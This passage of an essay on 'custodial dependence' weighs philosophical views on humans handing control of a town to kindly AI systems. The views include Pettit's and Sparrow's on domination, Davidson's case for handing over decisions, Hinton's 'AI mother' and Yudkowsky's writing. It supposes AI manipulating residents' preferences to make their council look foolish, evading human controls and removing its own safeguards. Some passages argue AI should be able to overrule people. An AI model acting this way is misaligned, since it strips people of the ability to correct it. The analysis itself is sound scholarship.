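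Capable and honest AI negotiators could make such agreements much easier. They could compare thousands of drafts overnight, find out what each side cares about most and notice cheating early. Davidson expects only a few countries and companies to matter and their leaders to deal with each other repeatedly, which favours cooperation.

Honest AI negotiators would still have to trust one another. Davidson points out that one country's AI could check whether another's was honest only by inspecting its code and training data. The second country might refuse, in case the inspecting AI passed secrets home. That AI can't prove it won't until somebody has inspected it too.

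The parties also have to agree on how to share the gains. In the table, an agreement adds 4 points, and each company could hold out for 3 of them. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out to Davidson that there is often no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. The co-author also thinks some leaders would knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting their AI do as it pleased afterwards. An honest adviser can't prevent such a deal by explaining its terms if the leader doesn't care what happens later.

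An agreement is harder to keep when more companies are part of it. If twenty companies each have an independent 95 percent chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all of them keep it is only 36 percent. Whether it matters that one company breaks its promise depends on the problem. If the other nineteen would lose little by continuing, they would have no reason to abandon the agreement.

Success could also create a problem, because people may be unable to change an agreement that nobody can break. Davidson suggests that the strongest commitments might require countries to hand full military power to AI. The town's budget depends on contracts among thousands of AI systems, and each contract could have been a good deal, negotiated honestly for willing clients. To stay in control, the clients would have to insist on agreements that people can understand and reopen. But an agreement that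 is easy to reopen gives the other side less security, so it may not end the race.

Better negotiators would probably prevent many harmful races, especially among a few parties who can watch one another. This supports Davidson's view that competition won't necessarily take power from everyone, but it is weaker evidence that people could still change the arrangements made on their behalf.

### Wishes that AI has shaped

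People may also stop wanting to be in charge. If AI writes much of what they read and talks with them every day, it will affect what they want. Kulveit told Davidson that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. Having the money to choose what to read gives people little protection if their earlier reading shaped the choice. Davidson answered that people will own the AI that produces culture and can direct that AI. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf said that people already own companies that produce clickbait, and that those owners want clicks.

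Another commenter was more hopeful, noting that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire although he was hostile to aristocratic power, perhaps because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI could give every side witty writers. If there is a limit to how engaging writing can be, people who favour human control might need only 1 percent of the resources to compete with opponents who have the other 99 percent. Readers could then choose the ideas they found most appealing, which would protect human control only if people still found it appealing.

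Work could change people's values too. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If the teams' work reflects different values from the work of people alone, and the teams win because they are faster, those values may spread through the economy and culture. This could happen even if every team member follows the assistants' suggestions willingly.

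Suppose 70 percent of the town's residents want the council to decide the budget, but after twenty years of excellent service from the AI, only 20 percent do. The AI will take over the budget if it follows their present wishes, but to follow their original wishes it will have to refuse what most of them now want.

The change may be reasonable if the residents have learned from experience that they don't need the council, just as most people no longer want to make their own butter. But the AI may instead have answered thousands of questions in ways that made the council look slow and foolish. The vote would be the same in both cases. The residents could ask themselves whether they would still approve of the change if they knew what had caused it, but they would probably have to ask the AI for the cause.

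No useful AI could avoid influencing people, since even a plain list of options has to put one first. Developers could forbid an AI to argue for its own authority, and auditors could check its conversations for violations. But that rule wouldn't stop residents from losing interest in their council because the AI did its job so well.

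## Whether kindly treatment is compatible with freedom

Residents who have stopped caring about their council may feel perfectly free. They live where they like and say what they like, and no AI system has ever stopped them. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as wanting to be "the family pet" of intelligent machines. Sparrow answers that the pet of a kind owner isn't free. They disagree partly about whether freedom means that nobody interferes with you or that nobody has the power to interfere.

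### Open doors and a doorkeeper

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people are free unless something prevents them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like his cell. Hobbes's view also implies that the town's residents would lose no freedom when their council lost its power, provided they no longer wanted that power. Berlin held that freedom requires other people to leave all of a person's options open, including those the person would never choose.

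Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's image of freedom as open doors. The doorkeeper can shut any door whenever he likes. He has never shut one, but people get through only because he lets them. They are free by Berlin's account, but Pettit says they are not, because the doorkeeper has the final say over where they go.

Pettit calls this idea of freedom republican, after the Roman republic. Romans regarded a slave as unfree no matter how much the master let the slave do. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. The employer lets her say what she thinks at election time, but she still depends on the employer's permission to speak.

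Pettit's definition of interference includes using force, attaching a penalty to an option, lying about an option and making a credible threat. An AI that made the council look foolish to keep people from voting would therefore interfere with their choice, even if it never tampered with a ballot.

### When power becomes domination

In his book *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit gave three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that:

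1. it is able to interfere with what the other does,
2. its power to do so is arbitrary, and
3. the interference would affect some of the choices open to the other.

Power is "arbitrary" in this sense if nothing forces whoever holds it to follow the interests and opinions of the people it affects, as those people see them. It need not be random or unjust. According to Moen's *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (2023), Pettit now prefers to call such interference "uncontrolled".

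*Digital Domination* (2025) describes republican freedom as both more and less than the absence of interference. It is less because people can be free despite interference with their choices, if they control that interference. In one of Pettit's examples, a man gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the man asks for the key that evening, the friend refuses. The friend is interfering, but on the man's instructions, so he isn't dominating the man.

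Governments interfere with everyone, for example by taxing them. Pettit judges whether this is compatible with freedom by whether people can effectively contest a decision that doesn't answer to their interests or ideas. A complaints office that never changes anything would fail this test.

Under Philip Pettit's "eyeball test" for relations between individuals, people are secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test doesn't require perfect protection, and a very timid person's fear doesn't count as a failure. It covers the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's own affairs. If a worker laughs at her employer's jokes because he could evict her, their relationship fails the test even if he never would.

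### Sparrow's argument and the replies to it

Sparrow applies these ideas to a friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI far cleverer than people that cares about their welfare. Luck sets out the argument in numbered steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. If domination is something we should not want, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
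4. Therefore, we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Two further claims support premise 3:

5. If domination is something we should not want, we should not want anything to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
6. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.

Most of the debate is about premise 6, because an AI's power might not seem arbitrary if the AI were friendly and, for instance, interfered only when that was in people's interests. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Freedom has to be resilient, so it can't depend on someone more powerful choosing not to take it away. Even when power is used for people's good, they are free only if they could resist it.

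The AI might also ask people what they wanted and then do it, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but says that power has to be "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if its reasons don't convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such an AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power, in which case it would consult people only for as long as it chose to.

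Sparrow says that even if designers instead made an AI that never wanted to harm anyone, people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design kept it from wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with the limit would count as a genuine agent. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might come to differ from theirs.

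Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would also fail the eyeball test. People would have reason to flatter it, as dogs please their owners to get fed, and worrying about how it might react would make it harder for them to plan.

### Whether the argument also counts against God

Luck replies by replacing the AI in Sparrow's argument with God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could prevent this. If Sparrow's premises are right, we should not want God to exist. Many people, including some nonbelievers, do want God to exist, so they would have to reject at least one premise.

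To avoid disputes between religions, Luck borrows a definition from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, for whom God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks that goodness follows from these qualities, because such a being would know which action was best and nothing irrational would keep it from acting accordingly. Luck then looks for a difference that would let Sparrow's argument apply to the AI but not to God:

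- **Goodness.** God would interfere only for good reasons, but Sparrow has already said that good motives don't prevent domination.
- **Consultation.** God might ask people before acting, but they could no more overthrow God than a superintelligence.
- **Agency.** Sparrow doubts that a machine incapable of unfriendly desires would be an agent. But a perfectly good God can't have immoral desires, and people rarely deny that God is an agent. Most human beings are likewise incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun.
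- **Equality.** Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

Luck finds no relevant difference. Sparrow's claim about agency even turns out to be weaker, because being unable to want certain things seems compatible with being an agent.

The comparison won't persuade someone who is content for there to be no God, or who would resent living under one. Sparrow could also answer that God is good by definition, whereas people have to take an AI's goodness on trust. This difference is real, but relying on it would change the objection to one about the AI possibly misusing its power. Sparrow set out to show that the power takes away freedom even if the AI is reliably kind.

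### Optimal freedom

Luck finally rejects premise 1, that we should want to be free, at least if "free" means as free as possible. Luck imagines two futures in which a friendly AI helps people transform themselves with new technology. In both, people become decadent and decide to protect their luxury by attacking any alien civilisation that might threaten it. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack.

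The future in which the AI can overrule people is plainly better. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", which means being as free as possible while a suitable being can still interfere when that is right. Interference would still reduce freedom, so not every wrong would justify it. The loss would be worth it to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not to stop one from scolding a child slightly too harshly.

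This doesn't show that the AI's subjects are free. Luck accepts that the AI dominates them and argues that this may not be bad. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise what they are giving up. The two agree more than their papers' titles suggest, and differ mainly over how valuable freedom is.

The story about aliens also justifies much less power than the town's systems have. It supports a guard who can prevent an atrocity against others, as a police force does. Residents who want to spend less on a storage site aren't threatening anyone, and an AI could have the power to stop a massacre but not to set their budget. Luck also isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of being to dominate people.

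### Whether better institutions could help

The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform institutions, for example by narrowing an agency's mandate or replacing its officials. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether this would work for a superintelligence with a limited role in government. In Rost's example, the law confines the AI to a task such as checking treaty compliance, and the AI at least tries to do its job. People must periodically renew its authority and may suspend or dissolve it.

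Rost concludes that a kindly superintelligence would still dominate people. Legislators can control a central bank because they understand enough to tell whether it is meeting its inflation target, and they can change its mandate if it isn't. The European Commission is unelected, but member states, the European Parliament and the courts can all challenge it. A right to overrule a superintelligence would be of little use if nobody could exercise it in practice. Rost argues that when the gap in ability is itself the source of domination, there is no institution to reform, and philosophers need a new account of what it would mean to contest such a power.

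An AI can be more capable than people without having power over them, though. A chess program can beat every human player, and a child can still switch it off. Rost's conclusion holds only if the AI could get around the limits on it, or if people couldn't tell when to enforce them. Rost considers only a single AI and grants that several systems checking one another might change the result. The systems might prevent any one of them from interfering at will, but people would still need some control over the group.

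### Whether there is a master at all

Pettit says that only an agent can dominate someone, and that it must know it has the power to do so. The agent can be a person, a group or an organisation. Pettit distinguishes an agent that can interfere with you now from one that might appear later. If a café is full of hostile racists, they dominate a customer when each knows that the others would back him up if he told the customer to leave. If each felt the same hostility but didn't know that the others shared it, they wouldn't yet dominate anyone as a group.

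The town's budget comes out of contracts among thousands of AI systems. If none of them could change it at will, and they couldn't coordinate to do so, then nobody has power over the residents through the budget. It would constrain them more like a river that they can't divert. Pettit treats such obstacles as limits on what people are able to do, which can matter a great deal but aren't domination. The system that runs the food depots, however, may dominate the residents if it is an agent that knows it could close them.

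Pettit's paper is a reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the main wrong in slavery and caste is that some people rank as the inferiors of others. Only individual human beings can be someone's superior in this sense, so an AI couldn't be. On Kolodny's theory, the town is therefore less objectionable than on Pettit's, and its residents would have a stronger complaint against ten human rulers than against machines that no human directs. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but he considers inferiority to another person the more obvious wrong.

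Kindness can also do more under Kolodny's theory than under Pettit's. Pettit uses the example of Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald might solve the problem of inferiority by refusing to use or welcome the power that the law gives him over Nora, but solving the problem of domination requires changing the law, however kind he is. Since the town's residents can't change the systems' power over them, Pettit's theory leaves them with a complaint that kindness can't resolve.

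### Four cases

A good parent has a great deal of uncontrolled power over a small child and mostly uses it well. The philosopher Anca Gheaus, whom Luck cites, accepts that this is domination but argues that parents should have such power anyway, because children would lose the care and intimacy they need without it. She concludes that parents should dominate their children as little as possible. The example supports Luck's claim that domination is sometimes right, but it doesn't suggest that the child is free. It also depends on children's immaturity, and Luck doesn't claim that adults are similarly immature. Children also grow up, and a court can remove them from a bad home, while the town's residents have neither way out.

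A patient under anaesthetic is more helpless than a child, but few people would call the surgeon her master. The patient agreed to a particular operation lasting a few hours, just as the man with the alcohol cupboard gave his friend particular instructions. Nurses, hospital rules and the law deter the surgeon from doing anything else, and the patient can sue afterwards. If the residents voted to give an AI permanent control of their budget, it would be as if the man had given away the key with no right to ask for it back. Their consent would be real, but it wouldn't let them control the budget afterwards.

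A citizen of a well-run state may have good schools and fair courts but no way to vote the government out. Pettit distinguishes three powers that would let a state dominate its citizens:

- It can stop them from leaving.
- It can single out individuals for worse treatment.
- It can impose whatever general laws it likes.

Open borders stop a government from trapping people, and the rule of law stops it from singling them out. But without elections or effective protest, the government can still make whatever laws it likes.

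Pettit accepts that citizens won't get every decision they want. But if a prison goes up behind a citizen's house, he thinks she should have good reason to believe it was just tough luck, and not necessarily the result of officials' ill will or indifference. That reason has to come from her equal share in a system of popular control. The unelected state may choose the best site available, but she has no share in controlling the officials who choose it. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book*, Pettit thinks the American colonists had grounds for revolt because the British crown could interfere with them at will, even though it didn't always do so.

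Someone who understands freedom as non-interference could reach the opposite conclusion if the unelected state interferes less than a badly run democracy. Boccacci (2023) discusses a similar case in *Domination and Freedom*. A slave has a generous master, few duties and plenty to live on, but if freed, she would be destitute and face constant interference. She might have more freedom as a slave, measured by the range of things she could do. Most people would find that hard to accept, which counts in favour of the republican view.

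The last case is an AI designed so that it can't interfere with people. If it can only answer questions, and nobody depends on the answers, it doesn't dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, because domination requires the capacity to interfere. But an AI this limited couldn't manage a town's food supply. A system that allocates food, money and land constantly affects people's options, so its designers can at most ensure that it interferes only in approved ways.

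Whether people are free under a kindly AI depends on whose judgment it has to follow. Suppose a man's alcohol cupboard has a time lock. If he sets the lock himself, he controls it, even though it won't open when he begs. If his grandfather set it and nobody can reset it, he has no control, even if the lock can't want anything and the hours suit him. An AI designed to do only what its builders thought good for people would be like the grandfather's lock for everyone born later. An AI that had to follow people's own current judgments would be compatible with their freedom, provided they could tell when it had stopped doing so and correct it.

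### A power that nobody will ever use

Defenders of freedom as non-interference can explain much of what is wrong with having a master. They measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions that person can take, now and later, allowing for the chance that somebody will interfere. Moen describes an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer in which a bully lets Ernest eat an apple only after Ernest has flattered him. Ernest can eat the apple, but he can't both eat it and keep his dignity, so he has lost an option. A master who might turn nasty also reduces the slave's freedom, because he makes interference more likely.

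This explanation depends on probabilities, so it gets weaker as the master becomes more reliably kind. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the master will stop the slave from travelling next year, she is clearly less free to travel than other people. If the chance is one in a billion, the difference is too small to matter. But on the republican account she is still unfree, because she travels only with the master's permission.

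In Kramer's "Gentle Giant" example, a giant strong and clever enough to rule her village hates the idea of interfering with anyone, so she goes to live in distant hills. The chance that she will ever use her power is effectively zero. Kramer thinks it would be odd to say that she makes the villagers unfree, and concludes that power reduces freedom only if somebody will or might use it.

Boccacci takes a middle position, arguing that domination may leave the amount of freedom unchanged but make it less valuable, because people value freedom for more than what it lets them do. On this view, residents under a perfectly kind AI could have as many options as anyone else and still lack something worth having. Someone who accepts this can avoid calling the villagers unfree, but has to give up Sparrow's claim that a friendly AI would make people slaves.

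In practice, the two ideas of freedom often support the same laws. Moen argues that enforceable rights let people look one another in the eye and also make interference less likely. The two ideas would diverge under a reliably friendly superintelligence, which could make interference extremely unlikely without giving anyone a way to prevent it.

Sparrow's argument therefore depends most on a claim in premise 2, that a power takes away freedom even if nobody will ever use it. Without that claim, an AI certain to leave people alone would be no threat to their freedom. The claim is persuasive when applied to masters, employers and kings, but part of its appeal may come from fear of what they might do, since people can never be sure they will stay kind. It is much less persuasive when applied to the giant in the hills, whom people have no reason to fear. Sparrow gives good reason to think that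 friendliness alone can't make an AI's subjects free in the republican sense, but not that losing that freedom would be a disaster if the AI were certain to behave well.

Unlike the giant, who retired to the hills, the town's systems decide what the residents eat and how their courts rule. If the systems would block a new budget that the council had voted for, they would be taking away an option, and the residents would be unfree even by Berlin's standard. If the budget would fail only because nobody can predict its effects, neither Berlin nor Pettit would call that a loss of freedom, but the residents would still have lost the ability to set a goal for their town and reach it.

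## What else would be lost or gained

Losing control of a town would matter less if people had been running it badly. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects to treating every handover of decisions to AI as a loss. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be much better in all three respects. He compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks refusing to hand decisions over to AI could be "a grave mistake".

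Leaded petrol is one of many historical examples. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, when public health experts were already warning that it was poisonous. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021. Many of the countries that sold it were democracies, whose voters could have ended the practice decades earlier.

Suppose that mistakes would kill 30 more residents a year if people, rather than AI systems, ran the clinics, roads and waterworks of the town in the opening example. Over the eleven years since the council last amended its budget, 330 more residents would have died under human control, or about one in 120, including some children, who never had a vote.

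Davidson also thinks handing decisions to AI could increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they want. He cares whether decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, not who makes them.

Much of the gain doesn't require anyone to give up control, though. An AI could have advised governments to ban leaded petrol, and they could have taken the advice while keeping the power to refuse it. Keeping control therefore causes harm only when people reject good advice. That harm may be well under 30 deaths a year, but it isn't zero, since people had good advice about lead a century ago and didn't take it.

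Davidson's case also depends on strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned, so it gives more support to a handover people can still review than to one they can never take back.

### The AI as a mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, reaches a similar conclusion because he fears that AI could wipe out humanity, a chance he puts at 10 to 20 percent. As Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that keeping AI submissive won't work, because it will be much cleverer than people and will find ways around their controls. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, though he doesn't know how to do it.

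Geoffrey Hinton wants AI mothers instead of AI assistants, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025).

Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet image dataset that helped start the current AI boom, told CNN the next day that this was the wrong framing. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and she said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to. But she didn't explain how people would stay in charge of something far more capable than they are. She called AI "a tool" at the same conference a year later, according to *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026). If AI remains a tool, people don't need it to care for them like a mother. Li and Hinton seem to disagree more about whether people will be able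 to keep their agency than about its value. Hinton compared regulation to a steering wheel, so he isn't asking people to stop steering AI's development now.

If Hinton is right, the real alternative to the town is extinction, not a self-governing society. But the baby in his analogy controls its mother only in a narrow sense, since it can get fed by crying but can't make her move house. The analogy also leaves out that a good mother raises her child to manage without her. An AI that behaved like a good mother would try to end people's dependence, if people could ever match its abilities.

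ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), an article from the Spanish news agency EFE, presents the image of AI as a mother alongside that of a tiger cub that may grow up to eat its owners. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) relays EFE's report that Hinton, speaking in Tenerife that October, questioned whether a protective disposition would last in a system that could rewrite its own code. In 2025 he had suggested that most AI mothers wouldn't want to remove their protective instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. That is a reasonable point about each system taken alone, but it is less reassuring if the few that did remove the instinct could outcompete the rest.

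### When nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom assumes that all this goes well and asks what people would do with themselves. Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, because many hobbies would lose their practical point too. A pill could keep people as fit as exercise does, and a machine could tend a garden better than they can.

Bostrom thinks much of value would remain. People could feel pleasure and have rich experiences, such as looking at something beautiful and understanding it. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do. Relationships would also give people tasks that no machine could take over, such as a father attending his daughter's wedding because she wants him there.

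The town's residents could have all of this. Being useless is also different from being powerless. Medieval serfs were useful but had almost no power, while a society that left all the work to AI could still vote on every important question. Its members would have to find things to do, as the town's residents do. Custodial dependence therefore causes only part of the loss of purpose, by taking away people's role in running the place where they live.

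### Achievement and a part in the story

Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels about the Culture describe a society much like the town. Superintelligent machines called Minds run it, and its people have everything they ask for and live in perfect health for about four hundred years. Banks wrote that the Culture could satisfy every desire from within except the urge not to feel useless. It deals with that urge by doing good works among less advanced civilisations.

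In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, argues that this remedy fails. He points out that the Minds could do the good works better and faster, so the people who take part are given roles only to make them feel needed. Good works would also run out once nobody was left to rescue. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four children are "just along for the ride".

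Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine the same wealth, health and freedom without any Minds. Anyone who would prefer that world agrees that the Minds take something from people, which he calls their status as main characters. An imaginary opponent in the essay objects that people can't keep the wealth without the Minds, and Yudkowsky replies that this makes the Minds a necessary evil. The thought experiment can't show how much the loss matters. Someone who would give up a little to be a main character might not accept 30 deaths a year for it.

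Yudkowsky would like people to become more intelligent themselves, at a pace that suits them, and then decide what kind of galaxy to create. One reader replied that somebody out of six billion people will want to go as fast as possible, and will then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, just as a Mind would. Another thought the Culture's people do need the Minds, to protect them from humans who want to rule.

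Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes how help can spoil a person's achievements. He imagines an AI designed to ensure that somebody ends up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will make $999,750 on her own, so it gives her $250. If the AI would have made up any shortfall, she would have ended up with the same amount by staying in bed, even though she seems to have done nearly all the work herself. A second AI gives her $1,000,000 and then leaves her alone, so any work she does afterwards can still change how much she has.

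| What the AI does | She works | She does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Makes up any shortfall below $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The second AI gives her 4,000 times as much money as the first, yet the result depends more on her. So people can still achieve things with generous help if the helper doesn't fix the outcome in advance. Yudkowsky also warns that people who are sure of being rescued may stop trying, as some heirs to large fortunes do.

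His remedy is for AI to give people a world with better rules, which would be stable and simple enough for people to make their own plans. He got the idea from courts that follow precedent, which lets people predict how a court would treat a contract before they sign it. He admits that modern law is already too complicated for this, since no one can know all of it. A commenter worried that rules good enough to improve the world might be too complicated for people to use.

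If the remedy works, the town's systems could adopt it without giving up any power. They could give each neighbourhood a fixed sum to spend on whatever its residents wanted to build, and people who built a good swimming pool could be proud of it. People could therefore still achieve things under custodial dependence, but they would have no part in deciding what became of the town as a whole.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar distinction between being outperformed by AI and being directed by it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He worries that AI could "puppet" people by watching their every move and telling them exactly what to do and say. Their lives might be good in a sense, but they would lack freedom and any pride of accomplishment. He thinks people can find purpose in stories and projects they love without being the best in the world at them, provided society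 stops tying self-worth to economic value.

### Self-government for its own sake

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill described a government much like the town's. He wrote that even if a despot could be perfectly wise and well informed, the result would be "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He thought people develop their minds and characters partly by taking responsibility for public affairs.

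In Mill's argument, self-government is valuable for what it does to people, so an AI could in principle provide the same benefits through better schools and harder puzzles. But two towns could have the same budget and equally capable and happy residents, and differ only in that the residents of one chose the budget while the AI imposed it on the other. If the first town is better, self-government is worth something in itself.

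Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), raises the broader question of whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel. The machine can make someone feel that she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

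People might refuse only because they prefer the life they are used to. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to reality. In 2014 Dan Weijers asked some students a question close to Nozick's original. He asked others what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, so neither life was more familiar to him.

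| Question | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| De Brigard: stay, if told nothing about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard: stay, if in reality a prisoner | 87% |
| De Brigard: stay, if in reality a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers: plug in for life | 16% |
| Weijers: plug in a stranger who has lived half his life each way | 55% |

Attachment to a familiar life seems to explain much of the usual refusal to enter the machine, since the share choosing it rises from 16 percent to about half when people don't have to leave the life they know. But it can't explain all of it, because more than half of De Brigard's students who were told nothing about their real lives would still have left a familiar life to find out. These were hypothetical choices by students, some of whom may have doubted that the machine would work.

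Unlike in Nozick's experience machine, the food and friends in the town are real, and residents can know that they don't govern. Someone who would refuse the machine only because it is fake therefore has no similar objection to the town, but someone who would refuse because she wants to do things herself still does. Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result its user would have produced. The town is closer to that, although its systems needn't produce the results that residents would have produced. What disturbed him most about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us".

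Neither experiment offered people real comforts without control, so neither measures how much self-government is worth to them. Attachment to the familiar would also affect that choice by making people reluctant to change how they are governed, whether they govern themselves today or were born in the town.

### The ability to correct mistakes

Even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want people in control, because the AI's idea of welfare may be slightly wrong. Stuart Russell has pointed out that a system which pursues a goal hard will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. Suppose a town's systems count health, safety and reported satisfaction, but not a dark night sky. If brighter lamps prevent even one fall a year, the systems will light every field, and people there will no longer see the stars.

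Whether keeping control is worth its drawbacks then depends on how likely such mistakes are and how long they last. Suppose life is worth 100 points a year under a correct goal and 70 under a flawed one, and there is a 10 percent chance that the goal is flawed. If people give up control for good, they can expect 97 points a year. If they keep it, they lose 2 points a year to their own blunders, but they discover and fix a flawed goal after 50 years. Over a thousand years, they can then expect an average of 97.85 points a year, which is slightly better than giving up control. Keeping control would be worse if they lost more than 2.85 points a year to blunders.

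People can also replace a good goal with a bad one. If they had a 5 percent chance of permanently spoiling a correct goal at the start, the average with human control would fall to 96.5 points, and handing over control would be better. The possibility of mistakes is therefore a reason to keep control only if people find more errors than they introduce.

An aligned AI might find its own errors. Davidson imagines millions of AI systems working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they are aligned well enough to make progress, they can improve their successors, which will make further progress. This could remove many flaws that people would never notice. But it works only if the systems look for their own errors. If they treat it as settled that welfare means health, safety and satisfaction, better research will only make them better at providing those three things. Davidson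 also acknowledges that AI might not be motivated to help, or that people might solve the technical problem and still not align AI with human interests.

Ideas about what is good also change. If someone in 1700 had built a perfectly obedient AI to preserve the best opinion of the day, it might have protected slavery for centuries. William MacAskill similarly warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that advanced AI could lock in one generation's values, so that they govern every later one. Slavery ended partly because enslaved people resisted it and others changed their minds. In a society that nobody can redirect, neither resistance nor changed minds could end such a practice.

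Designers could instead tell the AI to follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. That would let its aims improve, but somebody has to choose the method for working this out, and a mistake in the method could be just as permanent. People who keep control can also go backwards morally, for example by bringing back slavery after abolishing it. They are betting that moral opinion will improve more often than it gets worse, or at least that they can recover when it gets worse.

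### Whether contentment shows that nothing is wrong

Almost everyone in the town might say they are happy with how it is run, but this could be because their wishes have shrunk, without their noticing, to fit what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences. He discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour, though he has learned nothing new about them.

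Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, thought this made people's own reports a poor guide to how well they were doing. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, who were one of the most deprived groups in the region.

Sen had independent reasons to believe that the widows were badly off. The town's residents are healthy, safe and well fed, so anyone who calls their contentment adaptive must already think that lacking control is a deprivation. If people adapt to what they have, the residents would probably be content whether or not they had lost something important. That makes their contentment weak evidence against a loss, but it doesn't show that lacking control is one.

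The members of the Culture, the AI-run society in Iain M. Banks's novels, are happy, but their happiness can't show whether they would have chosen this life without ideological training. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* points out that most of the books take the viewpoint of the Culture's own members, and reads those members as a manipulated population. An essay in The New Atlantis notes that their language trains them in "correct" ideology, and that Banks knew this.

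People also give things up for good reasons. A woman who has chaired a budget committee for five years and hated it is rejecting the work from experience, not because it is out of her reach. The town's residents have never had that choice, but the town could let some of them control a real part of the budget for several years and then ask whether they wanted to keep it. If nearly all of them gladly gave it back, their contentment would be much better evidence than it is now.

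### What theories of welfare imply

Hedonists think that only pleasure and suffering affect how well a life goes, so they must say that the town is a good place to live if its people feel good and will go on feeling good. Control matters to hedonists only through its effects on feelings, but those effects could be large. In a 1976 study by the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, residents on one floor of a nursing home were told that they were responsible for their own rooms and time, and each was given a plant to look after. Residents on another floor were told that the staff would take care of them, and nurses watered their plants. The people with more responsibility became happier and more active. Eighteen months later 15 percent of them had died, compared with 30 percent on the other floor, though with only 91 people in the study that difference could be due to chance. A hedonist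 would therefore want the town's residents to run their own homes and gardens, which they can do without controlling the budget.

Preference theorists hold that a life goes well if the person gets what they want, so residents who don't want to govern lose nothing by not governing. But a resident who wants the council to decide the budget, and wrongly believes that it does, is worse off on this view even if she never finds out. A hedonist would deny this. Many preference theorists count only the wishes people would have if they were well informed and not manipulated. They can't judge the town until they know what its residents would want under those conditions, and they can't infer that from how satisfied the residents are now.

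Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge and achievement, and some include self-direction. The residents have friends and can have achievements, but they don't understand how their society works. If having a say in one's society is also on the list, they have lost something however happy they are. An objective-list theorist could still think the town is no worse than a self-governing one, because health and long life are usually on the list too. The theorist would have to decide whether a say in the budget is worth 30 deaths a year, a smaller number, or none.

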